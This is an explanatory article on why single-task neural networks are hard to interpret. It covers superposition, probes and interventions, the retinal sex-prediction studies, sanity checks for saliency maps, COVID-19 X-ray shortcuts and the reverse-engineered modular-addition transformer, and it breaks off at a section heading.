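# Why single-task neural networks are black boxes, and attempts to make their operations traceable

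## Why a network trained for one task is hard to explain

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure finds from examples rather than a person choosing them by hand. Many are single-task networks, which learn to compute only one kind of output, such as a diagnosis, the sum of two numbers or the next move in a puzzle. Such a network is a black box if people can observe its inputs and outputs but nobody can state the steps in between in terms a person understands. The law professor Frank Pasquale made the phrase popular in 2015. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) notes that people now use it both to say that they do not know how a system works and to complain that this blocks public scrutiny. Publishing a system's files would answer much of the complaint, but even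 engineers who have every file may still not know how the system works.

A neural network trained for one task is narrow only in its output. An engineer can point to the part of a pocket calculator that handles carrying, but a neural network's narrow task doesn't make it that easy to explain, because of how the network computes and how training set its parameters.

### Weights, activations and training

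A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule is the rectifier, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

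A network small enough to write out can compute the distance between two numbers, a and b. It has one "hidden" layer of two neurons between input and output. One neuron computes max(0, a − b), the other computes max(0, b − a), and the output neuron adds the two. For the inputs 7 and 4, the hidden activations are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For 4 and 7, they are 0 and 3, and the output is again 3. This network is easy to understand because each hidden activation can be described in words. The first is the amount by which a exceeds b, and the second is the amount by which b exceeds a.

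A network usually gets its weights through training, which starts from random values. The training procedure runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, expresses the error as a single number called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times. The method for working out the shifts, backpropagation, applies the chain rule from calculus. It is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course on machine learning often write their own version. The trained network is harder to understand. The same paper imagines a network that does one job from Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which is to decide whether each of 1,834 basic graphs can be coloured with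 four colours. An observer could say at any moment which graph the network was analysing but, unlike with Appel and Haken's own program, could not in general say how it was evaluating that graph.

The difference arises because the loss depends only on the output. A second network for the same distance task, with inputs that are never negative, has three hidden neurons, which hold max(0, a − b), a and b. Its output is twice the first value, minus the second, plus the third. For 7 and 4, the hidden activations are 3, 7 and 4, and the output is 6 − 7 + 4 = 3. For 4 and 7, they are 0, 4 and 7, and the output is 0 − 4 + 7 = 3. Both networks give the same output for every input, so both get a perfect score on every training example, but no hidden neuron in the second holds the amount by which b exceeds a. There are endless other variants, because doubling a hidden neuron's incoming weights and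 constant while halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. The survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) lists this lack of a unique solution among the things that hurt transparency.

Scientists who build a model in the older way have less of this problem, or none, because they derive the intermediate steps from theory and so give them meanings before anyone runs the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) observes that the interpretation of a deep network, by contrast, may rest entirely on what people take its inputs and outputs to be.

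Zachary Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the usual measures of performance compare only a network's predictions with the correct answers, so they don't show how it reached those predictions. He describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the hospital records, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept their risk down, and the test score would not have revealed the problem.

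### What people mean by opacity

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. Opacity can have several causes, and the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in *How the machine ‘thinks’* (2016), which discusses spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems.

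An algorithm can be opaque for three reasons. A company or a state may keep it secret. The code may be open to a reader who cannot read code, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy. Or the algorithm may operate at a scale and complexity that make it hard to follow. These reasons do not always occur together. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) mentions a program that courts use to estimate the likelihood that a person will reoffend. Judging by its documentation, the program is a black box in one sense but not in another. A court order could end secrecy and a training course could end illiteracy, but neither would help engineers who built a network and have all its weights, yet still cannot say how it arrives at an answer.

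A network can be hard to explain in two ways, which Lipton distinguishes. He calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Any sort of model fails this test if it is large enough. This includes rule lists and decision trees, and Lipton allows that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very large one of either. He calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A tree with a million such nodes is decomposable, but nobody can simulate it. A network with twenty neurons might be simulatable but not decomposable, because a patient person could do all the sums and still have no idea what any of the intermediate numbers stood for.

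That last condition should count as a fourth sense of opacity, the lack of concepts that match the internal values. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes deep networks as fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every weight is open to inspection. However, they lack an interpretation of the resulting expression in terms of the network's subject matter. An article in Communications of the ACM discusses people's puzzlement that the nodes of a dog-recognition network do not correspond to a wet nose, ears and fur, and questions why they should. Training rewarded the right answer, and looking for a wet nose is only one way for a person to reach it.

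Philosophers disagree about how permanent this opacity is. Vincent Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes the ordinary black box, where analysts do not know what a system does, from "deep opacity", where they cannot possibly know. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that learned systems are often opaque in principle because they form their own models of the patterns in their data. That seems too general, since people may still be able to describe a model that a system formed by itself, and only work on particular networks can settle whether they can. Philosophical work on this question has begun to draw on experiments. In *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025), the philosophers Raleigh and Knoks cite Burrell, studies of the inner workings of individual networks, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022),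 in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues study how networks store many features in few neurons.

Even a person who understood everything a finished network computes could be unable to explain how training arrived at that set of weights and not another. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) identifies three obstacles to explaining this: training is sensitive to its starting point, it feeds back on itself, and the effect of any change depends on context.

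### Features that share neurons

Features are properties of the input or of the computation that a network represents. A feature is often spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. This arrangement, called distributed representation, makes it hard to find a network's concepts by studying one neuron at a time. If each neuron stood for one feature, someone could go from neuron to neuron, see which inputs raised its activation, and write down a label. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) places scientific models on a related scale, from those a reader can interpret part by part to those a reader can interpret only as a whole.

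One form of sharing is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. That sounds impossible, and a small calculation shows how it works. Suppose a network that sorts pictures has to store three features, fur, wheels and water, in two neurons. The two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 from the origin, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

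- fur is (1, 0)
- wheels is (−0.5, 0.87)
- water is (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature of size 1 is active, the network adds its arrow to the activations. (These two neurons have no rectifier, so their values can be negative.) To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the two coordinates of that feature's arrow and adds the products. With fur alone active, the activations are 1 and 0, and the readout for fur is 1. The readouts for wheels and water are −0.5 each, because the arrows are not at right angles. A rectifier then turns the negative readouts into zero, leaving 1, 0, 0, the correct values for fur, wheels and water.

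| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readouts (fur, wheels, water) | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| water | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| fur and wheels | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features active, the readouts still pick out the right pair, but at half strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel and nothing is left. The scheme therefore works well when features are rare and seldom occur together. In a set of expert comments on a language-model study, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache make the stronger claim that sparse concepts can share dimensions without interference (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form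 a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In the two-neuron example, that holds only while a single feature is active. Layers with thousands of neurons have far more room, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to one another grows much faster than the number of neurons.

The neurons in this example are hard to label. Neuron 1 responds to all three features, positively to fur and negatively to wheels and water. Neuron 2 responds to wheels and water in opposite ways and is at zero for fur, for an empty picture, and for wheels and water together, so no sensible label fits it. The meanings belong to directions in the plane, and a plane has infinitely many directions, so a researcher who does not already know the three arrows has to find them. This is a large part of why having all the numbers helps so little. Because a person designed this example, it proves that superposition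 is possible and needs few resources, but does not show how much of it a given trained network contains.

### Where a system keeps its intermediate results

To follow a computation, a researcher needs to know what each intermediate value means and where to find it. A system's working memory is the part that holds intermediate results for later steps to read and change. A trace is a record of which results the memory held, in what order, and how each led to the next. Three designs keep working memory in different places.

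A recurrent network processes its input in steps, for instance one word or one frame at a time. At each step it computes a fixed-length list of numbers, the hidden state, from the new input and the previous hidden state. A network that adds up a column of figures has to keep the running total somewhere in this list, because nothing else carries over from one step to the next.

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, has no such loop within a single pass through its layers. For each token (roughly a word or part of one), it carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in, so later layers can use it. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in the same set of comments that working memory must be in the residual stream. A model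 that answers (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass needs something that stands for seven, although seven is in neither the question nor the answer. Information passes between layers only through the residual stream, so seven should be in it, probably as a direction. Nanda offers this as reasoning from first principles and adds that if only one later circuit reads a result, the network may store it in some private form instead of a direction that other parts share.

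An explicit store is a memory that people designed as a separate component, such as a table with numbered rows, a list of program variables, or a written plan. The rest of the system reads and writes entries through defined operations. Software can log each operation, which gives a complete record of which entry changed and when. But people can tell what the entries mean only if the designers also fixed their format. A table row that contains the word "Paris" is readable, whereas a row of 500 learned numbers is as hard to interpret as the hidden state.

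### Reading a value and showing that it matters

The standard way to find a concept in a network's activations is to train a simple classifier called a probe. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know whether the concept applies, and record the activations h. They then fit weights w and a constant c so that w · h + c is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations carry information about the concept.

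A probe can detect information that the network does not use. In the first of the two distance networks, the hidden activations are max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), so a probe for the concept "a is larger than b" need only compare them, and it will be right whenever the two numbers differ. But the output neuron adds the activations, so the output does not depend on which one is larger. Swapping them by hand, from 3 and 0 to 0 and 3, changes the probe's answer to "b is larger" but leaves the output at 3. A probe can also mislead if it is too powerful. A classifier with several layers of its own might work out the concept from raw pixels, and its success would then reflect its own computation rather than the network's. This is a reason to keep probes simple and to try the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

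Exchanging the two activations was an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal value to test whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. If the first hidden neuron holds the amount by which a exceeds b, and the network passes this amount on as the distance, then changing that activation from 3 to 5 should change the output from 3 to 5, and it does. Nanda observes that most methods for finding a concept's direction are purely correlational, so an intervention provides causal evidence that they lack.

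Interventions bring further problems. Nanda expects errors in an estimated direction to matter more when researchers push activations along it than when they only read from it. Even when the direction is exactly right, superposition can make the result ambiguous. In the picture-sorting example, if only wheels is active and researchers add the arrow for fur, fur then reads 0.5 and wheels drops from 1 to 0.5. If the output changes, the cause may be the increase in fur or the drop in wheels. Good experiments therefore check that unrelated outputs stay the same and that a random push of the same size does not have the same effect.

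The goal of all this testing is a faithful explanation, one that describes the computation that produced the output. A plausible explanation is much easier to get, but it may not be faithful. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses moves in a game and another explains the strategy in words. Its builders trained the second model to match explanations that human players had given, so its sentences may sound right without describing how the first model chose. He warns that people who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce misleading ones. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, carry some of the same risk.

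*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* says that no good explanation is faithful to every aspect of a system, and one that left nothing out would be as hard to understand as the system itself. It is more reasonable to ask that an explanation specify which part of the computation it covers and predict what will happen when someone changes that part. Even then, several explanations may fit the same network.

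### Variables and algorithms

Nanda also distinguishes between finding the variables a network holds and finding the algorithm that computes them. If researchers locate seven in the residual stream halfway through (3 + 4) × 2, and replacing it with eight changes the answer from 14 to 16, they have found a variable that affects the answer and learned that the network adds before it multiplies, but they still do not know how it added. It might have looked up a stored answer for 3 and 4 or applied a procedure that works for any two numbers, and these methods would behave very differently on sums outside the training examples. To find out which it did, researchers have to identify the circuit, the small set of connected parts that does the adding, and work out what each part contributes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the search for such mechanisms as the defining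 aim of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that studies the internal workings of trained networks.

The same gap exists in systems with an explicit store. The log may contain a readable but wrong entry at step nine and still not show why the learned part of the system wrote it. That can be enough for a doctor, who needs the variable to overrule a mistaken finding, but an engineer who wants to know whether the mistake will recur on next year's scanner probably needs the algorithm.

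Whether either approach is worthwhile depends partly on its drawbacks. Analysing a finished network doesn't affect its accuracy, but it takes researchers' time, often a great deal even for a very small network. Building a readable stage into the design may reduce accuracy or require people to label thousands of intermediate results by hand. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports that philosophers dispute the supposed trade-off between opacity and understanding. It also describes a view that people can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings. Lipton cautions against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy an institution's bias against new methods. These arguments are hard to settle in general because they concern particular systems and uses.

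Three questions therefore apply to every attempt to make a network's operations traceable. Can an observer trace single variables, their order, or the algorithm that links them? What evidence shows that the trace is faithful, and did anyone intervene on the values or only read them? How much accuracy did the network lose by being made transparent, and how much extra labelled data, computing or human labour did this require?

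## Medical image networks that rely on cues doctors cannot name

Eye doctors examine photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for signs of disease. The photographs show the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye; a branching tree of blood vessels; and the macula, the area of sharpest vision, with a small central pit called the fovea. Doctors are not trained to tell a patient's sex from these photographs and cannot do so, but a neural network can, with few mistakes. This makes the retina an unusually hard test for methods of explaining networks, because experts have no concept that researchers could look for inside the network.

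### Predicting sex from the retina

A team at Google Research found the effect while looking for signs of heart disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering in 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on about 1.78 million photos from 284,335 patients. Most of the photos came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. Each network had 22 million weights, and the team averaged the outputs of ten networks.

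On new patients from both sources, the networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.97. This means that for a randomly chosen man and woman, a network would give the man's photograph the higher score for "male" about 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

To find out where the information was, the team used soft attention, in which a network learns how much weight to give each region of the image. They drew those weights over the photograph as a map. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each prediction, in shuffled order, and ticked the features each map highlighted. They did not know what the maps were meant to explain. For sex, they agreed that 78% of maps highlighted the optic disc and 71% highlighted the blood vessels. They also marked half of the maps as highlighting something non-specific, such as the circular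 border of the photograph.

These maps are weaker evidence than they look. The team trained separate, smaller and less powerful networks to produce them, and these may rely on different cues from the accurate networks. The disc and the vessels are also the most conspicuous things in any retinal photograph, so highlighting them does not narrow down the possible cues very much.

### The search for the cue

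Later maps did not all highlight the same part of the eye. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, built a network with a tool that requires no coding. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs from the same source as its training data and 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere, and the region around the fovea was important to its predictions. The review also describes a network by Munk and colleagues for which the optic disc was important.

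Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) changed the network instead of the map. They used a BagNet, which scores many small patches of an image separately and then combines the scores, so it cannot use relations between distant parts of the retina. The patch scores make up the output directly, so a map of them shows exactly how much each place contributed. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues summarize this work and report that evidence for "male" came mostly from the optic disc and evidence for "female" mostly from the macula. But Ilanchezian and colleagues could not say which property of the disc or the macula made the difference.

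Delavari and colleagues made the most direct attempt to name that property in a 2023 PNAS Nexus study. They trained a deliberately simple network on a much smaller collection of 3,306 photographs, and it reached an AUC of 0.73 on patients from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on a public dataset. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), describes a more complex network that scored 0.79 and 0.68 on the same photographs but produced less understandable pictures when the team tried to visualise what it had learned.

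The team then used the simple network to generate hypotheses. Besides heat maps, they used feature visualisation, which changes a photograph's pixels step by step to raise one of the network's outputs. Raising the "male" output added thick, vessel-like tubes and made the optic disc sharper, while raising the "female" output made the disc fade. The team used these pictures to list 14 measurable differences that might exist between male and female eyes. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, then tested the nine that passed on another 400.

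Five of the nine passed again. The table gives effect sizes, calculated as the difference between the male and female averages divided by the typical spread within each sex.

| Measurement | Effect in 100 photographs | Effect in 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Number of branching points and endings | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
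| Vessel cover, upper quadrant on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darkness of the ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 (not significant) |

The effects shrank because the team had used the smaller set to select the measurements, and selection favours measurements that chance has inflated. This is a good reason to run the second test. Yamashita and colleagues had earlier compared about 40 measurements between the sexes and predicted sex with 77.9% accuracy by combining the ones that differed. Delavari and colleagues point out that this earlier study used a single dataset and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The evidence for the dark ring is also weak. When the team left out eyes with mild, harmless abnormalities around the disc, the effect fell from 0.24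 to 0.20 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

Delavari and colleagues also tried teaching the differences to people. They showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinal photographs, one male and one female, and asked which was male. The doctors chose correctly 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training they reached 65.9%, and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did equally well. Everyone received both a description of the differences and 50 practice pairs with the answers, so the study cannot show how much each contributed to what people learned.

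AUC is also a score on pairs, so these people can be compared with the Google networks, although the photographs were different. The people sorted about 66% of pairs correctly, and the Google networks sorted 97%. The measurements would fall short of the networks by a similar amount. If a measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, an effect size of d sorts a fraction Φ(d/√2) of pairs correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The dark ring alone would sort 57% of pairs. If all five measurements were independent, they would have a combined effect size of 0.55 and sort 65%. They are probably not independent, because a retina with more vessel branches will usually have more branching points too. Sorting 97% would take an effect size of about 2.7.

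As of 2023, researchers had named some real differences between male and female retinas, but these explained only a small part of the best networks' performance. It is not certain that the networks use even these differences. In the earlier version of their study, Delavari and colleagues argue that they do, because the hypotheses came only from the network. But a vague picture can suggest a true fact about eyes that the network ignores, and the researchers measured eyes without testing what the network uses. To show that it relies on the dark ring, they would have had to darken the ring in a photograph, change nothing else, and check whether the "male" output rose by more than it does after a similar change elsewhere.

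### How a gradient heat map works

Most heat maps of this kind rely on gradients. During training, backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. With the weights held fixed, the same method can compute how the output f would change if each pixel changed slightly. The result for pixel i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, and a program colours the pixel according to the derivative's size. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the simple example of a function with two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights, w₁ and w₂. If the weights are 5 and 1, the first input gets a colour five times as strong as the second.

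A gradient describes only tiny changes. If a network is already very sure of its answer, the output may hardly respond to a small change in a pixel that it depends on. Expected Gradients, a more elaborate method, deals with this by comparing the image x with reference images x′. It moves gradually from the reference to the image and adds up the gradients on the way:

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at the points x′ + α(x − x′)

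Here α is a random number between 0 and 1, and the average runs over α and the reference images. For example, suppose a network computes the distance between two numbers, with inputs 7 and 4 and a single reference of 0 and 0. Everywhere along the path, the output rises by 1 per unit of the first input and falls by 1 per unit of the second. The method therefore credits the first input with 7 and the second with −4, and the credits add up to the output, 3.

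Other methods alter the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at each rectifier during the backward calculation. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, the last layer that retains positions in the image, and produces a coarse map of regions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the outputs of these two methods.

### Testing the maps

A heat map can look convincing even if it does not depend on anything the network learned. For example, a method that only traced edges would draw a neat tree of blood vessels on any retinal photograph. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the old. A network with random weights has learned nothing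 about the task, so if its map looks the same, the original map cannot have been showing what the trained network had learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They measured the similarity of maps with statistics such as rank correlation, which compares how the maps rank pixels by importance.

The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the weights or on the training data, although both methods had scored well on other measures of quality. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps from all methods that do not modify the gradients did change when the weights changed.

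Defenders replied that the test's results depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments with pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. A good map should highlight that object and differ clearly from the map of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so this evidence gave no reason to prefer either one. If a photograph contains only one object, however, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so similar maps don't necessarily mean that the method is at fault.

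This reply rebuts the charge that the method can never reflect what a network has learned. It does not show that the maps are right on an ordinary photograph, where nobody knows the correct map. Passing the test does not prove that a method is faithful either. *Investigating sanity checks* suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, in which case a map could change because of the noise. The outcome also depended on how the experimenters chose the random weights.

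The dispute matters for the retina research because Delavari and colleagues made their heat maps with Guided Grad-CAM. Their maps highlighted the optic disc and the vessels, which have the strongest edges in the photograph. The maps alone would be poor evidence of what the network used. However, the five differences between male and female eyes do not depend on the maps, because the team confirmed them by measuring new photographs.

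### Bodies and machines

X-rays also carry information about patients beyond the disease a doctor is looking for. In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues reported that networks can recognise a patient's racial identity in medical images. The Lancet Digital Health published the work in 2022 with the radiologist Judy Gichoya as first author. It is less clear here than with retinal images whether the cue lies in the patient's body or in the way a hospital made the image. Hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients and how they position people. If any of these differ between racial groups, a network could predict race without detecting anything about anatomy. A heat map cannot settle this, because a difference in exposure or processing may affect every pixel.

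Research on COVID-19 shows how badly a network can fail when it relies on a cue that comes from the hospital. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2021) to see what such networks learn. Joseph Janizek told the Allen School, the computer science school at the University of Washington, in 2021 that taking the images from different places allows a system to recognise the datasets without learning anything about the disease. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, because it gives the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere.

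The team built two datasets. The first combined 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, taken before anyone had COVID-19, with 408 from a collection that volunteers had gathered from scientific articles and websites. The second was meant to be fairer, because both its positive and its negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain. The team trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new images from both. In the 2020 preprint, networks trained on the first dataset scored an AUC of 0.995 on images from that dataset and 0.70 on images from the other. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset scored 0.992 and 0.76. Even the Spanish-trained networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing when the images came from different hospitals.

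DeGrave and colleagues considered less worrying explanations for why the networks did worse on X-rays from outside sources. Simpler networks might have learned fewer shortcuts, but they did no better on those X-rays. The images from articles might have shown unusually obvious disease, so the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, but the gap in performance remained.

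The team then used Expected Gradients to make heat maps of the regions that influenced the network's predictions. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look, but they often highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the small letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left or right. The style of these letters differed between the sources. The team also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed the letters.

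The team then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray and left the rest of each image unchanged. In the negative image, the network's output rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds. This is equivalent to raising the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost one in two, because of a label that has nothing to do with the lungs. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, although the network still classified it as positive. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect in nearly every case. In another negative image, the team moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, and the output rose by about 6.5. These edits are the study's most persuasive evidence because they show that the networks used the letters and the patients' position, which a heat map could only suggest.

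Testing in another hospital doesn't reliably expose such shortcuts. The team trained networks to predict a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or from back to front. These networks scored AUCs above 0.94 on images from their own datasets and from outside ones. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network can use sex as a shortcut at both and still score well. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. By the same standard, the two test sets in the Google study of the retina are weaker evidence than they seem, because both came from sources that also supplied training photographs. But men and women attend the same clinics, so the camera used is much less likely to indicate a patient's sex than the archive was to indicate COVID-19.

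The faulty models probably did little practical harm. Alex DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The publication also reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty systems, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research.

### Location, property and steps

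The COVID-19 researchers could interpret their heat maps because they already knew what a letter on an X-ray was. When a heat map of a retinal image is bright over the optic disc, the network might be using the disc's size, its brightness, the sharpness of its edge or the darkness of the ring around it. A heat map assigns a number to each place in the image, and these four properties occupy almost the same place. Delavari and colleagues tested all four, and their results supported only the darkness of the ring. Even for the letters, the swap did not show whether the networks responded to their shape, brightness or exact position.

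A heat map gives even less information about the steps between input and output. The two small networks discussed earlier, which compute the distance between two numbers using two and three hidden neurons, are an example. For the inputs 7 and 4, both networks have a gradient of 1 for the first number and −1 for the second. Their gradients also match for every other pair of different positive numbers, because gradients depend only on how the output responds to the input, and both networks compute the same function. Expected Gradients cannot distinguish the networks either. Guided Backpropagation can, giving 1 and −1 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other, but the 2 is wrong as a measure of how the output responds. A researcher has to examine the hidden activations to find out that only one of the networks holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first.

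## A small addition network taken apart completely

Examining hidden activations is easier when researchers already know how a task can be done. Nobody can say what a network should compute to tell a man's retina from a woman's, but mathematicians have long known how to do modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1, because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, and worked out from its weights how it got its answers. Several teams have since tested how complete their account is and whether other networks that give the same answers work the same way.

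### A late jump in accuracy

The network receives three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. Each token becomes a list of 128 numbers, its embedding. Four attention heads copy information about a and b to the equals sign's position, in proportions that depend on the input. A layer of 512 neurons with rectifiers processes the result, and a last set of weights turns the neurons' activations into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

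There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The team trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums, as a network would if it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported such delayed jumps, known as grokking, in 2022. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) says some researchers suspected the transformer design was responsible, until others found grokking in simpler networks.

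### Angles in place of numbers

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered places each number on a circle. At frequency k, moving from one number to the next turns the point by k/113 of a full circle. The network uses several such circles at once, and in the one that the team studied most closely the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With w = 2πk/113, it does the following at each frequency:

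1. The embedding weights turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The last weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) for every candidate answer c. The score for c is the total over all frequencies.

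For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 on this clock. At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. The angles add up to 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 after a full turn, which is where 17 is. The network never has to subtract 113, because angles repeat after every full turn.

The network adds the two angles indirectly, by multiplying their cosines and sines. The angle for 50 has a cosine of 0.34 and a sine of 0.94, and the angle for 80 has a cosine of 0.85 and a sine of −0.53. The cosine of the angles' sum is therefore 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53), or 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees.

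The right answer gets the maximum of 1 at every frequency, because a + b − c is then a whole number of turns. The table compares it with three wrong answers. The figures are rounded, with each frequency weighted equally.

| Frequency | c = 17 (right) | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
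| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 1 alone, 17 would score 1 and 18 would score 0.998, so a very small error could reverse their order. Frequency 14 separates 17 from 18 well but gives 25 a score of 0.998. Adding frequency 35 fixes this, because 25 scores −0.99 there. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, at 2.59 each, just over half the score of the right answer. The real network doesn't weight the frequencies equally. The signals the team read from its neurons were about one and a half times as strong at frequencies 42 and 52 as at the other three.

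### Evidence from the weights and from interventions

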